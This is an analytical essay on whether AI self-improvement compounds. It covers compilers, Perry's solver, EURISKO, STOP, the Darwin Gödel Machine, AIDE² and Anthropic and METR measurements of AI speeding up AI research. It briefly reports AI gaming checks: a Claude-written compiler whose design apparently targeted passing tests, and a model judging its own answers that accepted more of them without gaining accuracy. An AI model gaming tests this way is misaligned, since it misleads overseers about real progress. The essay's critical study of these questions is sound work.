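If effort grows in proportion to intelligence, I, and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets a faster explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which makes the rate of improvement proportional to I². He based this on the assumption that computers had historically doubled in capability every 18 months with roughly constant effort. The 18-fold fall in productivity contradicts this and suggests that improvements became harder to make, as in the research model.

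Thorstad argues that growth through several orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders haven't supplied the evidence it needs. He doesn't claim to have shown that an explosion is impossible. A series of redesigns that made AI ten times better and then stopped would be consistent with his view, though that improvement would still matter a great deal.

### Insight in one piece or in thousands

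In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that the compiler fails because it doesn't understand what programs are for. In the same debate, he used the word "insight" for knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, such as calculus. Tim Tyler asked whether he meant that compilers lack insight and that insight is "some kind of boolean substance", which a machine either has or lacks. Tyler thought that machines accumulate understanding of code in thousands or even millions of small steps.

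Real compilers largely fit Tyler's description. A compiler for graphics programs contains a rule that turns "(not a) and (not b)" into "not (a or b)", which saves one operation. Lopes and Regehr counted about 30,000 lines of C++ in the part of LLVM that makes small rewrites like this. Each rule is a piece of knowledge about programs, and together the rules do much of what a skilled programmer would do by hand.

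One reply to Tyler was that machines hadn't written any of those steps. That reply doesn't apply to every later optimization, because Souper and Magellan both discovered rules, though neither got better at finding them as a result.

The idea behind merge sort, splitting a problem in half, also led to faster ways of multiplying large numbers, but a rule about "and" and "or" doesn't help anyone discover multigrid. Small steps could compound if each made the next easier to find, and one large insight could lead to no others. So whether understanding comes all at once or gradually matters less than Yudkowsky and Tyler's exchange suggests.

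In LLVM, the existing rules have made new ones harder to add. The rules share code, so changing one can affect others, and some rules undo each other's work. One rule rewrites (−a) + (−b) as −(a + b), which saves an operation in some programs. But if a program also needs −a and −b elsewhere, the rewrite increases the number of operations from three to four.

### Redesigns that happen only once

Replacing the simple sort with merge sort is a design change that yields a gain of 50,000 times, but a gain that large can't be repeated. A million names can be arranged in 1,000,000! orders. Each comparison of two names has two possible outcomes, so in the worst case it rules out no more than half of the remaining orders. Any method that relies on comparisons therefore needs at least log₂(1,000,000!), or about 1.85 × 10⁷, comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort needs at most about 1.9 × 10⁷, so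 a better comparison-based method could reduce the worst-case number by less than 3%.

A designer could get around this limit by sorting names letter by letter, without ever comparing two of them. But every method has to read each name at least once, which takes a million steps. Merge sort takes 2 × 10⁷ steps, so further redesign can gain at most a factor of about 20.

The rest of a program can limit the gains much sooner. Suppose a program takes 1,100 seconds and spends 1,000 of them on the simple sort. Merge sort reduces the total to just over 100 seconds, making the program nearly 11 times as fast. An even faster sort would then make almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining time goes to other work.

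The commenter who cited the thousandfold gain expected an AI's choice of algorithms to reach diminishing returns too, though perhaps only after many orders of magnitude. The first such AI would probably rely on new algorithms, and people rarely find the best method for a hard problem at the first attempt. Someone replied that an imperfect method needn't leave much room for improvement. In sorting, the simple method left enormous room for improvement, while merge sort left very little. Nobody knows which of the two the first methods for designing AI will resemble.

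Making a program sort 50,000 times faster also doesn't make it any better at inventing sorting methods. One redesign can lead to another only if it improves whatever does the designing.

Lopes and Regehr propose a redesign of compilers that would do this to some extent. Developers would write rules in a separate, simple language instead of embedding them in C++ code. Other tools could then check each rule, detect conflicts between rules and generate a fast optimizer from them all. A search program would look for optimizations that the compiler misses, and developers would add these in a general form and search again. Adding a rule would be easier and safer than it is now, so the redesign would improve the process of improving the compiler as well as the compiler itself. But Lopes and Regehr expect the searching to continue only until the compiler performs a large fraction of the profitable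 optimizations that the language can express. Going further would require extending the language.

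## Programs built to improve their own improver

Since the early 1980s, programmers have built programs that, unlike an ordinary compiler, can rewrite their own improver, the part that finds and makes improvements. Most got better at first. The early ones soon stalled, and even the most careful experiments of 2026 don't show later improvers outperforming earlier ones by growing margins.

### Perry's self-improving problem solver

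Around 1965, while in high school, R. Michael Perry had the idea that if a computer worked on its own intelligence, each improvement would help it make the next, and progress would accelerate. He enrolled at the University of Colorado in 1976 to build such a program and received a doctorate for it in 1984. He described it in a column for Cryonics (1999), a magazine about preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them.

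Perry's program solved problems by searching for answers with high scores. Each problem came with a starting object, a list of ways to change it, a way to turn it into a finished answer, and a test that scored the answer from 0 to 1. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the answer is a route through a set of cities, and shorter routes score higher. The solver used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose which changes to make. A better solver needed fewer steps to find a good answer.

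Since the solver was also code, Perry could make "find a better solver" one of its problems. The score for this problem was an "IQ", the candidate solver's average performance on a set of computer-generated test problems.

The programmer Finney (1999), in *Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI*, compared the process to a doctor treating a patient. Both start as identical copies of the solver. The doctor changes the patient's heuristics, measures its IQ, and uses the result to decide what to change next. After a while, a copy of the improved patient replaces the doctor. If the changes have made this copy a better problem solver, it should also be better at improving the next patient.

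The main run took about 90 minutes on a VAX-11/780, a late-1970s computer. It produced a solver with a different mix of heuristics and a higher IQ, which Perry then set to work on itself. After two or three rounds, the resulting solver couldn't improve itself any further in the time allowed. Perry described it as "still very far from spectacular".

Some of the improvement also came with a loss of speed. Perry tested an improved solver on a travelling salesman problem that was not part of the IQ test. It usually found a shorter route than the original solver in the same number of steps, but the time per step varied. When Perry compared the solvers by machine time, the new one was clearly better only if both started with a simple heuristic.

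### Why Perry's program stalled

Finney suggested two reasons. One was that the program had reached a local optimum, a design that no available change would improve, even though a very different design might have been much better. The other was that each improvement made the program more complicated and therefore harder to improve. He proposed measuring this with a ratio:

intelligence gain = increase in intelligence / increase in complexity

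If a program becomes 10% smarter but 20% more complicated, the ratio of the first increase to the second is 0.5, and Finney expected such a program to make little progress. If it becomes 50% smarter and only 25% more complicated, the ratio is 2, and each improvement makes a bigger one possible. The ratio could change, so a program might improve quickly for a while and then slow down.

Finney's ratio resembles the feedback factor k but is harder to apply. It treats a program that is 10% more complicated as 10% harder to improve, which isn't necessarily true. Perry's doctor chose changes from a menu and tested them, so it didn't have to understand the patient's code. Complexity could still have slowed each test, but nobody measured how much it contributed to the stall.

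Yudkowsky replied that Finney's explanations were too general for what was probably a simple program. In his view, a limited set of heuristics could make only a limited set of improvements. After those improvements, the new heuristics might work faster, but they couldn't find new kinds of improvement. He thought a faster computer would only have produced the same results sooner.

That explanation fits a program that chooses from a menu, but the claim about speed goes beyond the evidence. Perry's last solver failed to improve itself "in the allotted time", so with more time it might have succeeded. Perry wondered what would happen on his 1999 desktop computer, which he estimated was 10,000 times as fast as the VAX, and he intended to find out.

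In another message, Yudkowsky added that a program unable to recognize a local optimum and think its way out probably couldn't understand its own design well enough to improve it. Finney had already pointed out that people might have the same problem, though it is much harder to see what human intelligence can't conceive of than what a simple program has overlooked.

Perry eventually found a weakness in his snowball argument. Suppose a solver called Pete spends 24 hours improving itself and becomes a better solver called Joe. On a problem that takes a month, Joe has little advantage over Pete, because Pete can spend the first day turning itself into Joe and finish only a day later. Perry concluded that self-improvement gives a program a head start, which matters less as the task gets longer.

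This describes well a process that stops producing improvements after a day. But if Joe kept improving at an accelerating rate, being a day behind could be a serious disadvantage. Pete also has to know to improve itself before starting.

### EURISKO's heuristics for changing heuristics

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began with AM, a program that used heuristics to explore mathematics. Lenat and Brown explained in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM uncovered new fields but apparently couldn't discover powerful heuristics for exploring them. Lenat also blamed this for AM's failure in *EURISKO*, and he built the program EURISKO to overcome it.

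In EURISKO, heuristics were data that other heuristics could edit. Some heuristics suggested new ones, and these could also modify each other. For example, EURISKO started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and later moved on to cases close to the extremes. Lenat applied it to circuit design and to Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. EURISKO's fleet won the championship even though the program had never played against a human.

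Lenat stepped in to prune EURISKO's heuristics, and he estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the victory. Even with his help, the program eventually ran out of useful changes. Accounts of EURISKO describe individual discoveries rather than giving a score for each round, so it is hard to tell how quickly its gains shrank.

Lenat and Brown's explanation is that AM stored mathematical concepts as short programs in Lisp, which suits mathematics, so a small change to the code often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics written in the same way were much longer, and a small change usually produced nonsense. Lenat needed a language in which small changes to a heuristic's text made small changes to its meaning. He said that most of the conceptual work on EURISKO went into finding a representation that let heuristics modify themselves without constantly breaking.

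In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that EURISKO stalled because it lacked insight, so its changes were either blind or the product of simple rules. A commenter replied that insights run out too, and that neither people nor computers have a rule that yields ever-increasing gains. Lenat and Brown were more specific, explaining what made good heuristics hard to find. Their explanation is compatible with Yudkowsky's, since a good representation contains knowledge about which changes are worth trying.

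Lenat next worked on Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer by hand. Language models instead learn from enormous amounts of text and code, and can suggest sensible changes to most programs, so researchers could try self-improvement again with a much better source of ideas.

### STOP and the quality of the language model

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short improver that takes a program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve, and scored each new improver by how well it improved programs for another task.

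The improver could change how it used the language model. For example, GPT-4 suggested genetic algorithms, which combine parts of good answers and keep the best results. The language model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the scoring method didn't change.

In the main test, the improver worked on a program that had to find a hidden pattern. Each example was a string of ten zeros and ones, with a label showing whether the number of ones in certain positions was odd or even. The examples didn't show which positions counted, and some labels were wrong. The average score on new examples rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The same loop can therefore make results worse if the model isn't good enough, and a bad rewrite may have lasting effects because it becomes the improver for the next round.

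The researchers also tried a successful improver from the fourth round on five other tasks. It scored higher than the original improver on all five, though by very different amounts. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

Both improvers started from the same programs, so this is good evidence that the later one was better at improving other programs. But as Zelikman and colleagues note, such an improver isn't necessarily better at improving itself. They also chose the number of rounds in advance, so the experiment doesn't show where the gains would have ended.

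### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs with tests on programming tasks.

The program starts with a coding agent, software that lets a language model read, write and run code. In each round, the program picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. That agent analyzes its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code. The program is more likely to pick agents with high scores and few descendants, but it can pick any agent in the archive.

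An agent could change its tools, its instructions, and how it organized its work. For example, it added more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. It couldn't change the language model, the tests, or the rules for choosing which agent to modify next.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the program for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench (real programming problems from Python projects) and Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages). They also tested versions with part of the method removed.

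| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full program after 80 rounds | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Same improver in every round | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modify the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On SWE-bench, the version with a fixed improver gained 19 percentage points before levelling off, while the full program, which could change its improver, gained 30. Letting the improver change also seems to have made failed rewrites less common. About 51% of the full program's new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% for the fixed improver.

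In the line of agents leading to the best one on SWE-bench, scores fell below the parent's in rounds 4 and 56 before later versions overtook it. Without an archive, a bad change could hold back every later version. Always choosing the highest-scoring agent also worked less well, so the agent that programs best isn't necessarily the best starting point for further improvement. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a 2025 successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses this by judging an agent by its descendants' performance.

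A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, which makes it hard to repeat. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the full program three times on Polyglot to check how much results varied. The scores averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the ten-point advantage over the fixed improver on that benchmark.

But by round 60, the two versions differ in both their improvers and the agents those improvers are working on. The full program might do better partly because its agents are easier to improve. A fair comparison of the earlier and later improvers would give them the same agent to work on.

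### Comparing earlier and later improvers

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe a swap test, in which researchers give an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the systems they produce. Among 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver, but only four had run this test. To support a claim of compounding, researchers need a series of swap tests in which the gains from better improvers keep growing.

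The Darwin Gödel Machine also had a fixed procedure for telling agents what to improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too. They ran the new program for 100 rounds on two tasks: predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and writing the rewards that a simulated robot learns from. The improver added a record of past scores and a memory of what had and hadn't worked.

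The researchers then gave the program a new task, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They held each improver fixed for 50 rounds and repeated the experiment five times. The gains below are on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means every grade matches the human expert's.

| Improver | Starting grader | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.00 |
| Original | From the earlier runs | 0.10 |
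| From the earlier runs | Original | 0.62 |
| From the earlier runs | From the earlier runs | 0.63 |

The later improver did far better than the original when both started with the original grader. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a program can improve its improver, which self-compilation can't do, and that the improvement carries over to a different subject.

The size of the gain is misleading, though, because the original grader scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format. Some of the later improver's gain therefore came from correcting the format, and the test doesn't show how much.

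The advantage also faded when both improvers could keep changing. After 200 rounds, the program that started with the earlier runs' results scored 0.64 and the one that started from scratch scored 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is much like Perry's story of Pete and Joe, in which earlier self-improvement gives a head start that matters less over a longer task.

If better improvers also improved themselves faster, the gap should have widened. But the test may have left too little room for a wider gap. Starting from a grader designed by people that scored 0.67, the program raised the score only to 0.70. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

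### Seven improvements in eight days

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which works on a harder kind of task. AIDE² rewrites an agent that does AI research, such as training models and designing better algorithms. Each version of the agent gets the same dollar budget and is scored on data it can't see while working. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if it beats the best score so far.

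In an eight-day run, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that people had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the human-designed agent on four benchmarks not used to select it. One of these, weather forecasting, was unlike any of the selection tasks. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

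Two of the seven improvements came in the first six steps, and the other five took another 79. The improvements didn't come faster as the agent got better, but there was little reason to expect them to, because the human-designed agent proposed every rewrite in the main run and didn't benefit from the better agents it produced. In this respect, AIDE² resembles the fixed-improver version of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

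Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues also used one of the new agents as the improver. It continued to produce accepted rewrites, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it was better at this than the human-designed agent. Results varied too much between runs, and repeating the experiment enough times to find out would have cost too much. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the new agent satisfied Sunehag's criterion for even one step. That criterion requires each successor to need less work for the next comparable improvement.

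### What limits these programs

All of these language-model experiments kept their models frozen. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue that an agent's returns diminish as long as the set of changes it can reach stays fixed. Rewriting the software around the model can enlarge that set, but they expect a frozen model to cap the gains eventually. They propose an experiment to test this argument but haven't run it.

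Results from the Darwin Gödel Machine give some support to the idea of a ceiling. The best agent scored 50.0% on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used during the run. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with only 19.0% for the starting agent using the same model. With o3-mini, the best agent scored only 33.0%.

On Polyglot, the software's improvements helped a stronger model much less. The program developed its best Polyglot agent with o3-mini, raising the score on the full benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 35.6% and the improved agent scored 36.8%. Some of the program's discoveries may have only made up for o3-mini's weaknesses.

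A fixed test can limit progress even when the model could do better. Once an agent has solved nearly every task, its scores no longer show which changes are improvements. An unreliable test can also give higher scores to changes that don't help. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a study in which a model judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them, while its accuracy on hidden questions stayed the same. AIDE² reduces this risk by keeping the data for the final score separate from the feedback the agent sees.

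*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) goes further by letting the evaluators evolve along with the agents. The evaluators change only at set intervals, so agents within each interval face the same test. It beat an earlier self-improving program on two coding benchmarks and could also work on tasks such as writing papers and proofs, which are hard to score with a fixed test. But when the evaluator changes, a higher score alone no longer shows that the agent has improved, so researchers still need a separate, fixed test.

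The best explanation for Perry's stall is that his program ran out of new changes to try, since it could choose only from those its menus allowed. A language model can suggest far more changes, and no one has shown that any of the newer programs ran out of them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, stopped after a planned 80 rounds, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues don't know whether a longer run would have produced further gains.

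More attempts can also raise scores without making the improver better. *Dalek* (2026) cites an experiment that compared automatically rewriting the software around a model with using more computing power on each task, giving both approaches the same feedback and computing budget. Rewriting the software didn't consistently produce better results, and the rewritten software brought only limited gains on new tasks.

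## AI that speeds up the making of AI

Companies train AI models on thousands of specialized chips. Much of the work is running kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. An AI that writes a faster kernel for training its successor is doing something close to C1 compiling S. But the successor might be better than the original AI at writing kernels, whereas C2 is no better than C1 at compiling.

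### Faster code for training AI

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is a programming agent that works much like Magellan. Gemini models propose changes to a program, and an automatic test scores them. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up the matrix multiplications in a kernel used to train Gemini itself, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

The second figure is much smaller because training involves a lot of other work. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves about 19% of its own running time. If that saving was 1% of the total training time, the kernel originally took up only about 5% of it. Even a kernel that took no time would have shortened training by only about 5%.

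Suppose the next Gemini finishes training 1% sooner and, generously, that the next search for faster kernels finds 1% more than it otherwise would, with nothing else about AI development changing. The feedback factor k is then 0.01, so the total gain is 1%/(1 − 0.01), or about 1.01%, almost all of it from the first round.

The engineering time AlphaEvolve saves may matter more. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimize this kind of kernel from months of engineering work to days of automated experiments. Engineers who no longer have to tune kernels can look for other improvements, some of which could be worth far more than 1%.

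Newer models are much better at speeding up code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test that the company runs on each of its Claude models. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

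Every model faces the same task, so the test shows that the later model is a far better improver, much as a swap test would. It doesn't show why, since people could have made Mythos Preview better at this without any help from Claude. Anthropic also warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it shouldn't be read as a speedup of real training. Companies have already tuned the code for their largest models, so that code has far less room for improvement.

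Anthropic has also had Claude write kernels for AMD's graphics chips, which the company had not used before. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) transcribed parts of a video about this work that Anthropic made for investors. Moving Claude to a new family of chips had previously taken dozens of engineers months. A Mythos model made the move to AMD in three days with almost no human help, and Claude wrote or adapted nearly all the kernels. Anthropic now has more chips to choose from, though it only has to make the move to AMD once.

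### Compilers written by AI

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel, had written a C compiler. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile Linux.

Even with all its optimizations turned on, Claude's compiler produced slower programs than GCC did with optimization turned off. The agents had also relied on GCC. To find the files their compiler was getting wrong, Carlini had GCC compile most of Linux and left the rest to Claude's compiler. Claude's compiler also couldn't compile itself, because the agents had written it in Rust and it compiles only C.

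Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the code. In excerpts that Willison (2026) posted, Lattner compared it to what "a strong undergraduate team" might build before years of refinement. He thought some design choices were meant to pass tests rather than to solve problems generally. Anthropic has built stronger models since, so the comparison with GCC may not hold for a compiler written today.

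A smaller contribution went into LLVM, a compiler that people use. In 2025, Alex Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, noticed that LLVM lacked an optimization for a kind of division that rounds up. He gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, only test cases and asked it to add the optimization. Gaynor had confirmed with an automatic checker that the optimization preserved a program's behaviour. He then reviewed Claude's code carefully, and LLVM's developers accepted it after requesting changes.

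Chiang's claim that human programmers made all the improvements to compilers was already too strong, given Souper's discoveries, and it is now out of date. AI can write a whole compiler and add an optimization to one of the best existing compilers. People still chose the goals in both cases, but that is a much smaller role than the one Chiang had in mind.

Compiler gains still don't compound, because Claude made the improvements in both cases, and a slightly better LLVM does almost nothing to make Claude a better programmer.

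### Multipliers that stack

Anthropic's investor video also includes a claim, quoted on Willison's weblog, that "compute multipliers" compound: "They stack." The claim comes from a section on computing power with Tom Brown, one of the company's founders. A compute multiplier is a better method that gets the same result from less computing power. With a fourfold multiplier, for example, a model that used to need 100 units needs only 25.

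Stacking means multiplying. If a fourfold multiplier and a twofold multiplier work independently, a company that has both needs only an eighth of the computing power. Researchers call the combined effect of more chips and better methods effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines its growth between two models as the factor by which a team would have had to increase its computing power to match the later model using the earlier model's methods. (METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models.)

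Multipliers can stack perfectly without compounding. Suppose three companies each find four twofold multipliers, but at different times:

| Company | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each wait is half as long again | Year 1 | Year 2.5 | Year 4.8 | Year 8.1 |
| Each wait is the same | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| Each wait is a quarter shorter | Year 1 | Year 1.8 | Year 2.3 | Year 2.7 |

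All three companies end up with methods that are 16 times as efficient, so their multipliers combine equally well. The gains compound only if each multiplier raises the rate at which the company finds the next. The second company's exponential growth in efficiency doesn't show that this happened, because its researchers might have found one multiplier a year even without using the earlier ones, just as an employee's salary can rise by 5% a year without the employee saving anything.

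The table can't show whether that happens. The third company might just be hiring more people, and the second might have strong feedback that exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding multipliers. We could find out with the windfall test, which involves giving a company a multiplier it didn't have to find and checking whether the next one comes sooner.

A fourfold multiplier lets the same chips train four times as many experimental models of a given ability, which probably helps researchers somewhat in finding more multipliers. The video also predicts that Claude will discover multipliers by itself, so that their number grows "faster and faster". Those gains would compound, but this is a forecast from a presentation meant to sell shares.

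### The work that AI doesn't speed up

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part of a job that doesn't speed up limits the whole. If p is the share of the time that the faster part used to take, and s is how many times faster it becomes, Amdahl's law gives

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 30 of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 73 days. If AI makes the coding instant, the project still takes 70 days, so the speedup can never exceed 100/70, or about 1.43.

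The limit on how much AI can speed up research rises as AI takes over more kinds of work. If AI does 60% of the work instantly, research can go at most 2.5 times as fast. At 90% the limit is 10 times, and at 95% it is 20. Research could therefore speed up more and more sharply even if AI took over tasks at a steady pace.

Anthropic has run into Amdahl's law itself. Claude writes so much code there that people can't review it fast enough, and *When AI builds itself* names human review as a new bottleneck. (Claude now also reviews every proposed change, which should relieve it somewhat.)

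But Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. When code takes less work to write, researchers may write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before, and some of these may save them other work. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If coding had taken half of their time, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to a factor of two. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) used economic models that allow extra code to replace other work, and they all gave a speedup of more than two. The simplest raises eight to the power of coding's share of the time, which gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

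These results hold only if a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. That is doubtful, since AI can write wordy code and people use it for things that hardly matter. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him, and Anthropic considers its eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

### How large r is, and whether chips are the bottleneck

Coding is only one part of research. If AI did all the research, whether AI progress accelerated would depend first on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. The threshold for acceleration is an r of one. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision.

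In a 2025 Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded from estimates like these that r is more likely than not to be above one. Later that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. With λ = 1, an r of 0.4 makes each doubling take 2.8 times as long as the last, while an r of 3.6 makes it take only 61% as long. At the median, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, a slight acceleration.

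The effects of researchers and computing power are also hard to separate in these estimates, because AI companies acquired more of both at the same time over the years covered. If some of the progress came from the extra computing power, attributing all of it to researchers overestimates r.

Computing power matters because researchers have to test their ideas, and AI can't produce chips by thinking. Economists describe this with a formula in which L is research labour, H is the hardware available for experiments, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If both carry equal weight,

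speed of research = (½·L^ρ + ½·H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is −1, this is Amdahl's law with half the work speeding up. The table shows what happens when labour grows and hardware stays the same.

| ρ | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| −0.25 | 2.7 | 16 |
| 0 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 0.6 | 4.6 | no limit |

(At exactly zero, the formula becomes the square root of L times H.)

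Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this with data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024, and got two contradictory answers. In their main calculation, labour replaces computing power easily, with a ρ of about 0.6. When they instead assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, extra labour brought almost no speedup. One reasonable change of assumption therefore moves the result from the bottom row of the table to the top.

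Davidson thinks the pessimistic version doesn't fit past progress in software. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew faster than companies' total computing power, so companies could run fewer experiments of that size. If software progress depended on such experiments, it should have slowed, and it apparently didn't. He also expects AI researchers to learn more from small experiments. These are good reasons to doubt the top row, but they don't show which of the other rows is right. If ρ is zero, r has to exceed two for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, and Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is well below that.

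### More code and longer tasks at Anthropic

By 2026, AI was helping enough with AI research for the effects to appear in companies' own records. Those records might show that AI is better than before, that it is improving at a faster but steady rate, or that its gains are compounding, meaning that earlier gains are causing the rate itself to rise.

*When AI builds itself* presents considerable evidence that Claude has improved. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Its success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, although another copy of Claude judged the results. In a March survey of 130 research employees, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

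Claude was also getting better at choosing what to do next, the part of research that people at Anthropic still mostly do themselves. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and showed various models the work up to that point. The best model of November 2025 suggested a better next step than the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's own choice had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

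Anthropic argues that even if Claude never learns to choose well, the evidence implies "compounding acceleration", because each person can direct far more work than before. That doesn't follow, because a single increase in researchers' output doesn't compound. If researchers get four times as much done, Anthropic's models may improve faster, but the rate stays at its new level unless the better models speed the researchers up again. As improvements get harder to find, that rate would eventually fall.

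The evidence that the rate is rising is weaker. Anthropic cites METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that AI can complete about half the time, with length measured by how long the tasks take people. This length used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. But the three Claude models that Anthropic lists as examples don't show this acceleration. The first could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, the second about an hour and a half a year later, and the third 12 hours a year after that. The length grew 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Three models are too few to overturn METR's trend, but they show that the measured trend can depend heavily on which models one counts.

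### A doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress

METR looked for acceleration more directly by examining Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks in the late summer and autumn of 2026 and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks.

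The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But counting the latest unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current speedup, though other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

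Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR worked out from the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which treats a doubling as a threshold, but it is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number.

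A comparison of two periods can show that the rate is higher, and METR's does, if not very precisely. It can't show whether the rate kept rising during the second period. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI's contribution must have been growing all the same. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see what Anthropic removed. Her argument goes like this:

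1. Progress comes from more training compute and from compute multipliers. If training compute grows no faster than before, multipliers have to arrive more than twice as fast to double the total. (If training compute had accounted for between a third and a half of earlier progress, they would have to arrive 2.5 to 3 times as fast.)
2. Finding multipliers takes both labour and experiments. If the two carry equal weight and the hardware for experiments doesn't grow any faster, labour has to increase by the square of the speedup. For a speedup of 2 to 3 times, that is 4 to 9 times as much labour.
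3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The number of human researchers grows at about its old rate, so AI has to add more and more labour merely to keep progress at the new rate.

Cotra guesses that Anthropic's researchers now work as if AI had made them about ten times as fast. Staff members' informal estimates average about twelve times, but people are known to overestimate how much AI helps them. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on the assumptions in its second step.

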